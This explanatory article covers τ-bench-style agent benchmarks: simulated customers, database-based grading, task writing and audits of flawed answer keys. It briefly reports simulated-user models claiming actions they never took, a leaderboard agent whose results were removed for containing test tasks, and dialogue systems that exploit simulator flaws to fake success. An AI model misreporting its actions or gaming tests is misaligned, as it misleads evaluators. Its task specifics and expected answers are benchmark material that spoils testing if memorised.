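# Testing AI agents in conversation: simulated users and policy-aware grading in the style of τ-bench

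## What the evaluation consists of and what it measures

An evaluation in the style of τ-bench tests how an AI agent handles a customer-service conversation. The agent is a language model that can send messages and call software functions. It acts as the service representative of a fictional business, such as an airline, while a second language model plays the customer. The two exchange messages until the case is finished, and the agent looks up and changes records along the way. A program then checks whether the final records are what the business's rules require. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, published the first version of τ-bench in 2024. The name is short for Tool-Agent-User Interaction Benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI systems.

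### The parts, and who can see them

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) simulates two businesses, an online shop and an airline. The airline has a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Neither party to the conversation can open the database directly, but the agent can access it through tools, which are short Python functions. Six of the airline's 13 tools write to the database, for example to book, cancel or change flights. The others search, calculate or hand the customer over to a human.

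The policy is a few pages of plain text covering bookings, changes, cancellations, baggage and refunds. The agent receives it in its system prompt, the instructions a model gets before a conversation starts. The simulated user has its own system prompt, which the agent can't see. It contains an identity, a request, some preferences and occasionally a mood. When the simulated user has nothing more to ask for, it sends a stop marker and the trial ends.

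The grader is ordinary code. It compares the final database with an answer key that the task's author prepared, and it checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed to hear.

| | Agent | Simulated user | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | yes | no | no (the answer key already reflects it) |
| Private user instruction | no | yes | no |
| Messages | yes | yes | the agent's |
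| Tool calls and their results | yes | no | only their effect on the database |
| Database | only through tools | no | final state |
| Answer key | no | no | yes |

Most of the difficulty comes from the "no" entries. The agent has to ask what the customer wants because it cannot read the customer's wishes. The customer cannot see the tool calls, so it knows only what the agent reports. It also does not know the policy, so it will request things the airline forbids and may agree to a bad proposal. Yao and colleagues defend this ignorance of the policy as realistic because real customers do not know complicated rules either, and they consider it the agent's job to cope with such customers.

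### A basic-economy ticket, turn by turn

In the paper's opening example, a customer with the account name mia_li_2017 has private instructions to change her most recent reservation so that she flies to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If that is impossible, she wants the agent to cancel and rebook. She is also supposed to be concise. The agent is not given these instructions. It has its tools, the current time (15:00 on 15 May 2024) and the policy. Two of the policy's rules matter here. Nobody can modify a basic-economy ticket, and a customer can cancel one only within 24 hours of booking.

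The simulated user asks for a flight change. Whether the policy allows it depends on her ticket, so the agent looks up reservation JK9O19. The ticket is basic economy, which rules out the change. The booking was made at 18:00 on 14 May, 21 hours earlier, so she has three hours left to cancel.

The agent tells the user that it cannot change this ticket but can cancel it and book a new one, and asks whether she wants that. She replies that in that case it should just cancel. The agent calls the cancellation tool only after this reply. This call is the first step that alters the database, and it changes the reservation's status to "cancelled". The printed example breaks off there, before the rebooking in her instruction is settled.

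An agent that did what the customer asked would have called the tool for changing flights, and the call would have succeeded. Yao and colleagues deliberately left these rules out of the software and warned in the full policy that the agent must check them itself. The database would have stored the forbidden change like any valid one, and the error would have shown up only when the grader compared the database with the answer key. An agent that only refused the change would also have failed, because the customer was entitled to a cancellation. The correct response depends on small details. If she had booked four hours earlier, the agent would have had to refuse the cancellation too, unless travel insurance applied or the airline had cancelled the flight. The agent would have had to refuse her first request even if she had held a more expensive ticket, because the full policy doesn't allow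 any ticket's destination to be changed.

### The formal model

Yao and colleagues write each task as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step and sees only part of its world. The state combines the database and the user, $S = S_{db} \otimes S_{user}$, where the user's part consists of the private instruction and the conversation so far. Each action is either a tool call or a message, and the resulting observation is the tool's output or the user's reply. The same tool call on the same records always gives the same result, but the user's reply is sampled from a language model, so a second run of the same task produces a different conversation. A reward function scores the end of the episode, and the policy partially describes how this world works.

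### Three abilities in one score

Yao and colleagues designed τ-bench around what they think a business needs from an agent before letting it serve customers. The agent must collect information by talking and by using tools, follow rules specific to that business, and do both reliably across very many conversations.

The airline's cancellation procedure shows why the agent must gather information. Before cancelling a reservation, the agent needs the customer's ID, the reservation number and the reason for the cancellation. No tool returns the reason, which appears only in the simulated customer's instruction, so the agent has to ask for it.

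The software enforces some rules, while others exist only as text, and this distinction is important for rule-following. If the agent enters a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error that even a careless agent will notice. But the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters, even though the free checked bag allowance ranges from none for a regular member in basic economy to three for a gold member in business class.

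An evaluator can check whether a set of tasks measures rule-following by deleting the policy from the agent's prompt and comparing success rates, as Yao and colleagues did. Without the policy, the success rate of GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, fell from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks and from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks. The shop's rules are close to common sense, so a model can do nearly as well without them by using the tools in the obvious way, and a good score there is weak evidence that it read the policy. The airline's rules are arbitrary enough that guessing does not work. The weaker GPT-3.5 fell only from 10.8% to 9.6% on the airline tasks, apparently because it could not use the rules even when it had them. Anyone who writes tasks for their own business can easily run the same comparison, and probably should before calling the success rate a compliance score.

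τ-bench measures consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent solves the same task in all of k trials. GPT-4o solved more than 60% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

### How this differs from other tests

Older tests of tool use, such as the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and ToolBench, give the model a request that contains everything it needs and check whether it produces the right function calls. Mia Li's case does not fit that form. If the request is "cancel reservation JK9O19 and book a new flight", the tester has already worked out what the model should do. A request to "change my flight" leaves out the fallback she would accept, and the model has nobody to ask about it.

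Autonomous tasks are longer, but the agent still works alone from a complete brief. In SWE-bench it fixes a fault in a software project, and in WebArena it carries out errands on websites. Several current business tests also involve no conversation, though they have strict rules and simulated workplaces, which people associate with τ-bench. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs independent tests of AI models, replaced the τ-bench family's banking tasks in its main index with one such test, AutomationBench-AA. It has 657 workflows across simulated business applications, and a single guardrail breach reduces a task's score to zero.

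*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has the most direct evidence of what the simulated customer adds to the test. It gave agents the same phone-support problems in two forms. In one, the agent talked to a simulated customer who had to operate the phone. In the other, there was no customer, and the agent got a written summary of the problem and control of every tool. Success was 18 percentage points lower with the customer for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini. Some of the gap may come from the better brief, since the agent working alone also received the criteria for success in writing. Still, a test without a customer would have missed a large part of the failures.

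The remaining alternative is to score an agent against recorded dialogues, which was long the usual practice in research on task-oriented dialogue (systems that book restaurants or hotels, for example). The system under test sees part of a recorded conversation and writes the next reply, but the recording then continues unchanged, whatever the system wrote. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, call the resulting problem policy mismatch, where "policy" means a speaker's way of conducting a dialogue, not business rules. In their example, a customer wants Indian food. The recorded assistant asked about the price range, and the customer replied "Expensive would be great." If the system under test asks which part of town the customer prefers, which is also a sensible question, the customer's next line is still "Expensive would be great."

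MultiWOZ is a collection of 10,438 recorded conversations. One system's replies had an average word-overlap score of 19.47 against the recorded replies, where higher means closer, but 4,686 of its 7,372 replies scored below 1. Many of those were presumably reasonable replies that the recorded assistant just didn't happen to give. When Cheng and colleagues had the same system talk to a simulated user instead, its success rate rose from 85.4% to 91.0%, and a different system ranked first.

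They also reported success near 98%, but that number needs more suspicion because they trained the dialogue system and the simulated user together, with a reward whenever the pair succeeded. Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, had already warned that a system trained against a learned simulator can pick up the simulator's flaws and turn failed dialogues into apparent successes. A simulated customer who can react fixes the mismatch, but makes the score depend on how that customer behaves.

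### From rule-based users to the τ-bench family

Simulated users long predate today's language models. Li and colleagues trace them to work from 1997 in which the simulator chose its next move by looking only at the system's last one. It had no memory of a goal and soon stopped making sense. The agenda-based simulator of 2007 fixed this by keeping its pending moves in a stack, a list read from the top. At each turn it takes one or more moves off the top and adds new ones in response to what the system does. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) classifies this design as a probabilistic framework, though people often call it rule-based. In practice, many versions, including the one Li and colleagues built for booking cinema tickets, do run on hand-written rules.

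That cinema simulator already had a hidden user goal and a success-or-failure verdict at the end. Unlike in τ-bench, Li and colleagues counted a dialogue as a failure when the agent correctly reported that no film in the database met the customer's wishes, because the customer ended up without a ticket. They conceded that one could argue the opposite, but thought the choice made little difference when comparing algorithms. It matters a great deal for a business with a policy, since half of what Mia Li's agent has to do is refuse requests at the right moment.

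Sierra released τ-bench on 17 June 2024. Its main changes were to replace the hand-written simulated customer with a language model that improvises around a written scenario, and to use that simulated customer to measure agents' reliability. Earlier simulators were mostly used to train dialogue systems.

The second version, τ²-bench, followed on 11 June 2025 and gave the customer tools too. Sierra's announcement, *𝜏²-bench*, illustrated the gap in the first version with technical support, where the agent can reset something on its side but the customer still has to restart the phone. Barres and colleagues added a telecom business to test this arrangement, which is called dual control. The formal model becomes a decentralized decision process with two players, each with its own actions and partial view of a shared world.

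τ³-bench, released on 18 March 2026, added spoken conversation, corrections to older tasks, and a banking domain. Earlier versions gave the agent the policy at the start, but in the banking domain the rules, and even the mention of some tools, are spread over 698 documents that the agent must search during the conversation (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, *τ-Knowledge*, 2026). *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study that reuses these tasks, defends this design because real organisations run on internal knowledge that no model saw in training. The best model passed about 25% of trials at release. At the start of December 2026, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* page was 51.3%.

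Sierra has since turned to whether a model can build a customer service agent. Its *Hyper-𝜏-bench* announcement describes reliable customer service by a model as "table stakes now". *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gives a developer agent a business's scattered records and a simulated client to question, then uses the older evaluation to test the resulting service agent on simulated customers it has never met. Agents built by the best developer agent passed 23.9% of those conversations, compared with 82.2% for agents prepared by experts.

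Related designs have appeared outside customer service. Ambig-SWE (2026) adds interaction to software tasks whose descriptions leave out necessary details. ICAE-Bench (2026) covers coding projects, and TheAgentCompany (2024) covers office work. Both include a stakeholder the agent can question, but according to a comparison by Shi and colleagues, neither evaluates the finished product by having it converse with users. DuplexWorld (2026) is closer to τ-bench and uses its database check and repeated trials to test voice agents in six simulated worlds.

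## Writing tasks with one right outcome, and auditing them

A τ-bench task has a single answer key, so grading is reliable only if the customer's instruction and the policy together allow just one final state. Much of the work of writing a task is ensuring this. If the task leaves a choice open, an agent that acts correctly can fail, and the error will go unnoticed until someone reads the transcript.

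### Why the grader needs a single answer

Yao and colleagues explain the requirement with an example of a missing payment preference. Their shop's policy requires a customer who exchanges an item to choose a payment method for the price difference. If the private instruction doesn't mention one, the simulated user makes one up when the agent asks, and may pick the credit card in one trial and PayPal in the next. The policy allows both choices and the agent carries out both correctly, but the answer key contains only one.

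If the simulated user picks each method half the time, an agent that never makes a mistake will pass half of its trials. Its pass^4 is $(1/2)^4$, or about 6%, and its pass^8 is below 0.5%. A very unreliable agent would get similar scores, but here the only cause is half a sentence missing from the instruction.

So the instruction has to settle every choice that the policy leaves open. In one shop task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. Her instruction therefore says that she prefers whichever option saves her more money and wants to know both amounts. In the answer key, the only change to the database is the return of the bottle, with the refund going to a specific credit card. The agent's messages must also contain the figures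 54.04 and 41.64. However, the instruction doesn't name a payment method, and the policy allows a refund to either the original payment method or an existing gift card, so the outcome is unique only if Mei Davis has no gift card.

The one right outcome can also be no change. The τ³-bench documentation for EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks, includes an airline task in which Emma Kim wants to cancel a reservation against the policy. She argues that she was out of town, and then that someone told her she didn't need insurance. The simulated user is also told that Emma doesn't want to cancel without a refund, which stops it from accepting a compromise that the task's writer didn't foresee. The answer key contains no actions, so an agent that does nothing also passes, which is a problem for the grader's design.

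The requirement rules out requests with many good answers, such as a customer who would take any cheap flight on Friday. Yao and colleagues accept this because otherwise, for every transcript, customers would have to judge whether the agent solved the problem and specialists would have to judge whether it followed the rules. With a unique outcome, people carefully work out the right result once per task, and a program checks each run against it.

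### Writing the shop and airline tasks by hand

Yao and colleagues designed the database tables, the tools and the policy themselves, borrowing from real businesses but simplifying heavily. Some of the rules both test the agent and make tasks easier to write. For example, an agent may change the items in a pending order only once and may not exchange a shirt for shoes, which limits the number of final states a conversation can reach.

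The τ-bench team generated the customer records with a program that GPT-4 wrote and the team corrected. It draws names, addresses and payment methods at random, and could produce 10,000 customers as easily as 500. The printed code gives each shop customer up to four payment methods, and allows one Visa and one Mastercard per person. A task writer who later writes "pay with the credit card" therefore has to check whether that customer has one card or two, and an audit later found that the writers didn't always check.

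The tasks took the most care. Each task's writer drafted an instruction, ran one trial with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, read the transcript and reworded anything ambiguous, repeating this until no ambiguity seemed to remain. The writer also drafted the answer key by editing the agent's tool calls from the transcript, which was easier than writing them from scratch. The team ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected those with a success rate at or near zero.

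If a competent agent never solves a task in 40 attempts, the task is either very hard or wrong, and reading the transcripts can show which. But this check misses two kinds of fault. If the instructions leave the payment method ambiguous, the success rate is near 50%, which doesn't look suspicious. And if the task writer has copied a mistaken tool call from GPT-4 Turbo into the answer key, later GPT-4 Turbo runs may repeat the mistake and pass. Yao and colleagues acknowledge an "implicit bias" from tuning the instructions with this one agent.

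They also read the 40 failed transcripts from a single GPT-4o run over the 115 shop tasks. Four of the failures came from typos or ambiguity in the instructions, which they then fixed, and the agent caused the other 36. One failure in ten is a tolerable rate, but this method finds an ambiguity only if it happens to cause a failure in that run, and the true number of flawed instructions was much higher.

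### Composing telecom tasks by program

For the telecom domain of τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues wrote small building blocks and let a program combine them. Each block is a single fault, such as airplane mode being on, and comes with three sets of functions:

- Initialisation functions create the fault, in the company's database or on the customer's simulated phone.
- Solution functions are the tool calls that repair it. They must be tools that the agent or the customer actually has.
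- Assertion functions check the final state, for example that the phone has service.

Faults that can't occur together go into the same group. The program composes a task by taking at most one fault from each group and joining their functions. If group $i$ contains $n_i$ faults, this gives up to $\prod_i (n_i + 1) - 1$ tasks, so three groups of two faults yield up to 26. Barres and colleagues built 15 groups around three complaints: no service, no mobile data, and picture messages that don't work. These groups gave 2,285 tasks. The benchmark uses a sample of 114, balanced by complaint and by number of faults, which ranges from two to nine.

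One of the simpler tasks combines airplane mode with a loose SIM card. The customer, John Smith, knows only that his phone has shown "No Service" for the past few hours, and he considers the problem solved when the status bar shows a signal. Before the conversation starts, the program calls one function that turns on airplane mode and another that unseats the SIM card. Both repairs use tools that only the customer has, so the agent must find the causes by asking him questions and then talk him through the repairs.

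| After this step | Airplane mode | SIM card | Is the phone connected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | on | not recognised | no |
| Customer turns airplane mode off | off | not recognised | no |
| Customer reseats the SIM card | off | working | yes |

The generator checks each task without running a conversation. It applies the initialisation functions and then the solution functions, and confirms that all assertions hold at the end and that the task remains unsolved until the last repair. Without the second check, a task could contain a fault that doesn't affect the customer, and the number of faults would no longer be a usable measure of difficulty. Difficulty rises as intended, and in 2025 GPT-4.1 and o4-mini solved almost none of the tasks that needed more than seven actions.

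The telecom grader checks only the assertions, so passing outcomes can differ in other fields. Any final state in which John Smith's phone is connected will pass. The task author doesn't have to specify an exact database, but the grader will miss an unwanted change, such as a different data plan, unless an assertion covers it.

The automatic checks prove that a repair exists, but not that the policy would lead an agent to it. Barres and colleagues dealt with this by having language models draft the telecom policy from the finished tasks and their solutions, then revising everything by hand. A company that already has a policy can't work in that order, so it has to test its tasks against that policy. The method also suits technical faults, which have a clear fix, better than disputes about refunds. Barres and colleagues say that adding new domains still depends heavily on human experts.

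### A bank with 698 documents

The banking tasks that Shi and colleagues wrote for τ³-bench are much larger. An average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents, and the longest requires 33 calls. The agent starts with 14 tools. It can use each of the other 51 only after finding its function name in a document. An agent that misses the document on disputes can't file the dispute, so a failed search shows up in the final database.

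With so many products and rules, someone writing a task can easily overlook a second right answer. Shi and colleagues reduced this risk by generating the facts before the text. Language models produced a structured table of the bank's products, with fees, interest rates and other attributes. They then distributed these attributes over document titles and wrote an article for each title. A program can check a task against the table. For example, if a customer asks for a savings account with interest below 3%, early direct deposit and no overdraft fees, a short test can confirm that exactly one account fits.

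The simulated customer's instruction also contains conditional rules for the moments that decide the outcome, and the customer improvises the rest. For example, if the agent asks about shipping, the customer requests express delivery. If the agent freezes all three debit cards, the customer mentions finding one of them in a jacket pocket.

Two reviewers who had not written the tasks then audited each one. They checked that the expected final state was correct and that the list of required documents had nothing missing or unnecessary. They also worked through at least one valid solution by hand. After the experiments, Shi and colleagues went through the transcripts again to look for shortcuts that let an agent succeed without the intended reasoning.

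They also varied what the agent could read, which tests the tasks as much as the models:

| What the agent gets | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | about 2% (average over models) |
| All 698 documents in its prompt | about 12% (best model) |
| Command-line search of the documents | 25.5% (best model) |
| Only the documents the task requires | 39.7% (best model) |

The first row is good evidence that agents need the documents for these tasks, whereas in the shop they could mostly do without the policy. Two of the 97 tasks (2%) check that an agent doesn't invent information when none exists.

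The last row shows that search explains only part of the difficulty. Even when given exactly the right documents, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 60% of the trials and solved only 26.8% of the tasks in all four attempts. Some tasks depend on the order in which the agent acts. In one, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and also raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

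The top score has since roughly doubled to 51.3%, but better models may not explain the whole rise, since Sierra lists banking among the domains whose tasks it corrected. Banking is still far harder than the earlier domains. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 24.7% on it in March, while *GRADUS* (2026), a paper on training agents, reports success rates for the same model of 88% on airline, 89% on retail and 92% on telecom.

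### What auditors found in the older tasks

By 2025, developers were quoting τ-bench scores when they released new models. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and shop task by hand for *SABER*, a paper from Amazon that mainly analyses which tool calls make agents fail. They judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions underspecified, and found that many answer keys were wrong. They estimated that these faults capped scores at roughly 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop.

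Barres and colleagues had already reviewed the same tasks for τ²-bench. They split each instruction into fields for the reason for the call, what the customer knows, what the customer doesn't know, and how to behave. They also read simulated conversations to look for missing details and tasks with more than one solution. According to Cuadron and colleagues, the faults in the two older domains remained after this review.

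*τ-bench (airline, clean)*, from Princeton University's HAL group, removes the faulty tasks instead of repairing them. It scores agents on 26 tasks and excludes the other 24 because of errors in the answer key or the instruction. It links to the Amazon paper, whose list of airline corrections also has 24 entries. However, it mentions two defects that aren't in that list, values of the wrong data type and requests for dates that have already passed.

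The main kinds of defect from both audits affect scores in different ways:

| Defect | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The key breaks the policy | A $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the customer neither changes nor cancels the booking | An agent that follows the policy fails, and one that breaks it can pass |
| The key contradicts the instruction | Bookings for Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson instead of Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson | A correct agent fails |
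| The key accepts only one of several right outcomes | No checked bags, although three free bags would also be right | A correct agent passes or fails by chance |
| The instruction lacks a detail | "The credit card", for a customer with two | The simulated user's choice decides the result |
| The request is impossible | A flight on a past date | No agent can do what the key demands |

The first kind is the worst for measuring compliance because it rewards an agent for breaking the rules. Mei Davis's order also appears in a task with a wrong key. The task calls for exchanging one of the order's items for the cheapest version, but in the key, the item is exchanged for itself.

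Some entries in the Amazon list only delete an unnecessary calculator call from the key, or allow the agent to cancel two separate orders in either sequence. These changes shouldn't affect the score from a grader that checks only the final database. Other entries solve the uniqueness problem in a new way, by listing several acceptable outcomes for one task, such as zero or three free bags.

Corrections can also be wrong. In one airline task, the original key has the agent look up Raj Sanchez's reservation and change nothing. Cuadron and colleagues added a cancellation because the customer says someone approved it by phone. But the airline policy that Yao and colleagues printed has explicitly strict cancellation rules, with no exception for such claims. Unless the reservation qualifies for some other reason, the corrected key requires the agent to take the customer's word for it, which Shi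 and colleagues count as an error in their banking tasks.

Sierra added corrections to the official benchmark with τ³-bench. In its repository, Sierra reports more than 75 fixes, largely based on the Amazon audit. They remove wrong expected actions, clarify ambiguous instructions, repair impossible constraints, and add fallbacks for simulated customers who had none. Sierra's announcement also credits contributions from users, including several from Anthropic, whose models the benchmark ranks. The repository lists the corrected domains as airline, retail, and banking, while the announcement lists airline, retail, and telecom.

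### How far the scores moved

Cuadron and colleagues tested three models on the original tasks and on their corrected set, τ-Bench Verified, and averaged three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

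After the corrections, GPT-5 went from last place to first on the airline tasks. The original order meant little, because only six points, or three tasks, separated the three models. Afterwards, 20 points separated first from last. In the shop domain, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 swapped places, but ended up less than one point apart. GPT-5's gain of almost 34 points on the airline tasks would make sense if it had been following the policy where the old keys violated it, but that is only a guess.

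Princeton's figures show a similar effect for more agents. In Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 13 agents had success rates from 21.3% to 58.8% on all 50 tasks, with an average of 44%. On its page for the 26 clean tasks, the range was 32.1% to 83.1% and the average 62%. If the two pages cover the same agents, those agents passed only about a quarter of their trials on the 24 excluded tasks. Some of that gap may reflect real difficulty, because complicated tasks are harder to write correctly, so removing faulty tasks may also have made the test easier. With only 26 tasks left, each one accounts for almost four percentage points of an agent's success rate.

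These pages are part of the reliability project described in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Ambiguous tasks are especially harmful there because the project measures an agent's consistency on a task as $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of trials that the agent passed. The measure equals 1 if every trial ends the same way. If a flawless agent passes only half its trials because the simulated customer picks between two cards at random, it scores 0.

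Sierra's announcement doesn't show how much the 75 fixes changed the ranking, because it gives no scores for the same agents before and after. *GRADUS* reports 88% for the airline tasks, well above the 70% that Cuadron and colleagues considered attainable on the original tasks, so its figure presumably comes from corrected ones. A similar revision of Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line work, was better documented. When the maintainers changed 28 tasks in May 2026, they published the pass rates for those tasks before and after. Agents had now solved several tasks that none had solved before, and every task in the benchmark had been solved at least once.

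### An audit, step by step

The following order puts the cheap checks first. It combines the methods above with a few additions that follow from the faults they missed.

1. Save the policy, database, tools, instructions and answer keys under one version number. Any later change to any of them gets a new number.

2. Give each task to someone who didn't write it and hasn't seen the answer key. This reviewer reads the policy, plays the agent with the real tools, and compares the resulting database with the key. If they differ, either the key is wrong or the task has a second solution.

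3. Take each value that the key writes to the database and find its source in the instruction, the records or the policy. A payment method, a number of bags or a cancellation reason without a source is a choice that the simulated user will make at random. Check phrases such as "the credit card" against the customer's actual profile.

4. Go through the points at which the agent might have to refuse or might find nothing suitable, and make sure the instruction covers what the customer does next. One airline customer in τ²-bench wants seats for herself and a companion. Her instruction tells her to book only for herself if the price exceeds $500, and never to accept another form of payment than a certificate.

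5. Run the answer key through the tools by program, starting from the original database. Look for error messages, wrong data types, past dates and exchanges of an item for itself. Then leave out each required change in turn and confirm that the task no longer passes.

6. Run repeated trials with agents from at least two developers, so that the wording doesn't end up suiting a single model. Five trials will reveal an even split between two outcomes 94% of the time. If the simulated user makes the rarer choice in only one conversation out of ten, it takes 22 trials to have a 90% chance of seeing it. With 40 trials the chance is above 98%.

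7. Sort the tasks by success rate and read transcripts from each part of the list. For tasks that no agent ever solves, suspect the key first. For tasks that agents solve sometimes, compare the final databases of the failed trials. If many of them ended in the same state, it may be a second permitted outcome. For tasks that every agent always solves, look for shortcuts.

8. Run the tasks again without the policy or the documents, and leave those that agents still pass out of any claim about compliance.

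9. Search the agent's prompt, examples and training data for the test tasks. In December 2025, Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* removed all results of one agent because its file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

10. Repair what can be repaired and exclude the rest, with a written reason for every change. If several outcomes are right, either tighten the instruction or list all of them in the key. A second person should check each correction against the policy, since an auditor can misread it as easily as an author can.

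11. Run every agent in the comparison on both the old and the new version and publish both results. A score from one version says little about an agent that someone tested on the other.

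## Building and checking the simulated user

Even a task with one right outcome gives a wrong score if the language model playing the customer doesn't follow its instruction. The model may leave out a condition, make up a detail or end the conversation too early, and the grader will count the result against the agent. The simulated customer may also reveal too much information, which makes the agent's work easier, and the score often doesn't show that this happened.

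### What the simulated user receives and does each turn

The prompt that Barres and colleagues wrote for τ²-bench combines a page of guidelines, which stays the same for every task, with the task's scenario. In one shop scenario, Ivan Hernandez wants to know when his order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier. If the agent can't cancel a single item, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only for a refund to a gift card. Otherwise he wants to leave the order alone.

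The scenario also lists what Ivan knows (his name, account name and postcode) and what he doesn't. He has forgotten his email address, so the shop's agent must identify him by name and postcode, the only other method allowed. He doesn't know whether the shop allows partial cancellations or gift card refunds, so the agent has to tell him. Under the policy, refunds go to the original payment method. Unless Ivan paid with a gift card, the right outcome is therefore an unchanged order, and the trial depends on the user model (the language model playing him) remembering his last condition.

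The guidelines contain the rules of disclosure:

- Wait for the agent to ask before giving a piece of information.
- Treat anything the scenario leaves out as unknown, and never invent it.
- Paraphrase the instruction instead of reciting it.
- Send one message at a time and continue until the task is complete.

The user model ends a trial by writing one of three markers, which mean that the customer's goal is met, that the agent has transferred the customer to someone else, or that the scenario doesn't contain enough information to continue. The third marker is useful to task maintainers because it usually points to a gap in the scenario.

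At each turn, the user model rereads its prompt and the whole conversation, then writes the next message. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, write this as

$$u_t \sim \pi_\theta(u_t \mid G, H_{t-1}, a_t),$$

where $G$ is the goal with its instructions, $H_{t-1}$ the earlier conversation, $a_t$ the agent's latest message and $u_t$ the reply. There is no separate record of which requests are still open. The model has to work that out again every turn while also checking its conditions and sounding like a customer.

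The customer's goal is set in advance. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) criticises τ-bench because its simulated user can't decide to drop that goal. Ivan can refuse a cancellation only because the writer of his scenario included the refusal.

### Four prompting strategies, and an agenda

Yao and colleagues tested whether a more elaborate procedure would make the user model more faithful. They ran the airline tasks three times under each of four strategies, with GPT-4o as the agent, and read 50 failed transcripts for each:

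| Strategy | How the user model writes a reply | Agent's success rate | Failures caused by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | directly | 36.7% | 2% |
| ReAct | after writing out its reasoning | 30.0% | 2% |
| Verify | drafts new replies until a model check accepts one | 39.3% | 4% |
| Reflection | revises its reply until the check accepts it | 40.6% | 4% |

They concluded that the strategies perform similarly, with reflection slightly ahead. The evidence for that lead is weak. With 150 trials per strategy, each success rate has a standard error of about four points, and the difference between 2% and 4% is one transcript. Success rate is also a doubtful way to rank simulated users, because a customer who reveals everything in the first message would probably raise it.

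Zheng and colleagues retested the same four strategies on the corrected airline and shop tasks with six open-weight user models. A model judge checked the user's behaviour directly in each conversation for faithfulness, obedience to the disclosure rules, progress towards the goal and correct format, and the score was the harmonic mean of the four pass rates. Reflection scored lower than the plain prompt for all six models in the shop. Verify scored higher in nine of the twelve combinations of model and domain, but by little more than one point on average. ReAct gained nine points with one model in the shop and lost almost nine with another.

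Their own design, ARGUS, brings back the agenda of the 2007 simulator. A parser turns the scenario into a customer profile and a stack of open requests. At each turn, the model updates the stack before writing its reply, using a few fixed operations. It can add an item, remove a finished one, modify one when the agent's message triggers a condition, or wait. The stack would hold Ivan's "if not, then" chain, so the model wouldn't have to work it out from a long history.

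ARGUS had the highest behaviour score in all twelve combinations, 2 to 22 points above the plain prompt. On tasks adapted from MultiWOZ, it beat the plain prompt with only three of the six models, so the benefit seems to depend on complicated conditional instructions. Zheng and colleagues used one model, Qwen3-235B, as both the agent and the judge.

Their results also confirm that the agent's success is a doubtful way to rank simulated users. With Qwen3-235B also playing the customer, ARGUS raised the airline behaviour score from 75.1% to 87.0%, while the agent's success fell from 47.2% to 42.4%. In the retail domain, both numbers rose.

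### Giving the customer a phone

For the telecom tasks, Barres and colleagues instead gave the user model a mock phone, a small database with 15 tools for reading its state and 15 for changing it. The scenario no longer has to describe the phone, because the user model can read its state with the tools.

For example, in John Smith's conversation about his lost signal, the agent asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he sees any signal bars. The user model calls a status tool, which reports that airplane mode is on, the SIM card is invalid and there is no signal. The user model then tells the agent about airplane mode and the missing bars but not about the SIM card, because the agent hasn't asked about it. The agent can't see the tool call, so it has to ask another question to discover the SIM fault.

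The test works only if the customer still needs help, so Barres and colleagues made the tools return only text that a phone's owner could understand. The user model may call a tool only when the agent requests the action. If the agent asks for several actions at once, the user model must reply that it can do only one at a time.

A simulated user built this way can still invent device settings or contradict itself about the network if the model doesn't call the tool, although Sierra said it would do neither. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) quotes a telecom customer, played by Gemma-26B, who says that he is turning off airplane mode and then that he has waited a bit. The model had not made the tool call to turn it off, and the phone stayed in airplane mode. In another trial the same model reported, "The little bar finished moving and it says it was sent!", although the last relevant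 check had failed. A program can catch the first kind of fabrication by comparing the customer's claims with the log of tool calls, which is impossible for a customer without tools.

### Personas and their measured effect

A persona is a description of the customer's character and skills that the tester adds to the scenario. τ²-bench has two. The easy one is a 41-year-old office administrator who is patient and confirms each step. The hard one is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing, interrupts with anxious questions and worries that a reboot will delete photos. Barres and colleagues randomly assigned each telecom task the easy persona, the hard persona or no persona.

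Agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian. Customers without a persona were about as difficult as the librarian, or more so, which suggests that "no persona" isn't a neutral setting. But each group contains different tasks, roughly 38 if the assignment was even, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. Running every task with every persona would remove that doubt but require three times as many runs.

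Difficult behaviour also matters in the older domains. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) simulated customers who digress, become impatient, send incomplete messages or ask for services the agent can't provide. Leading agents did significantly worse with these customers on τ-bench and MultiWOZ, even though the customers still gave the agent all the information it needed to complete the tasks.

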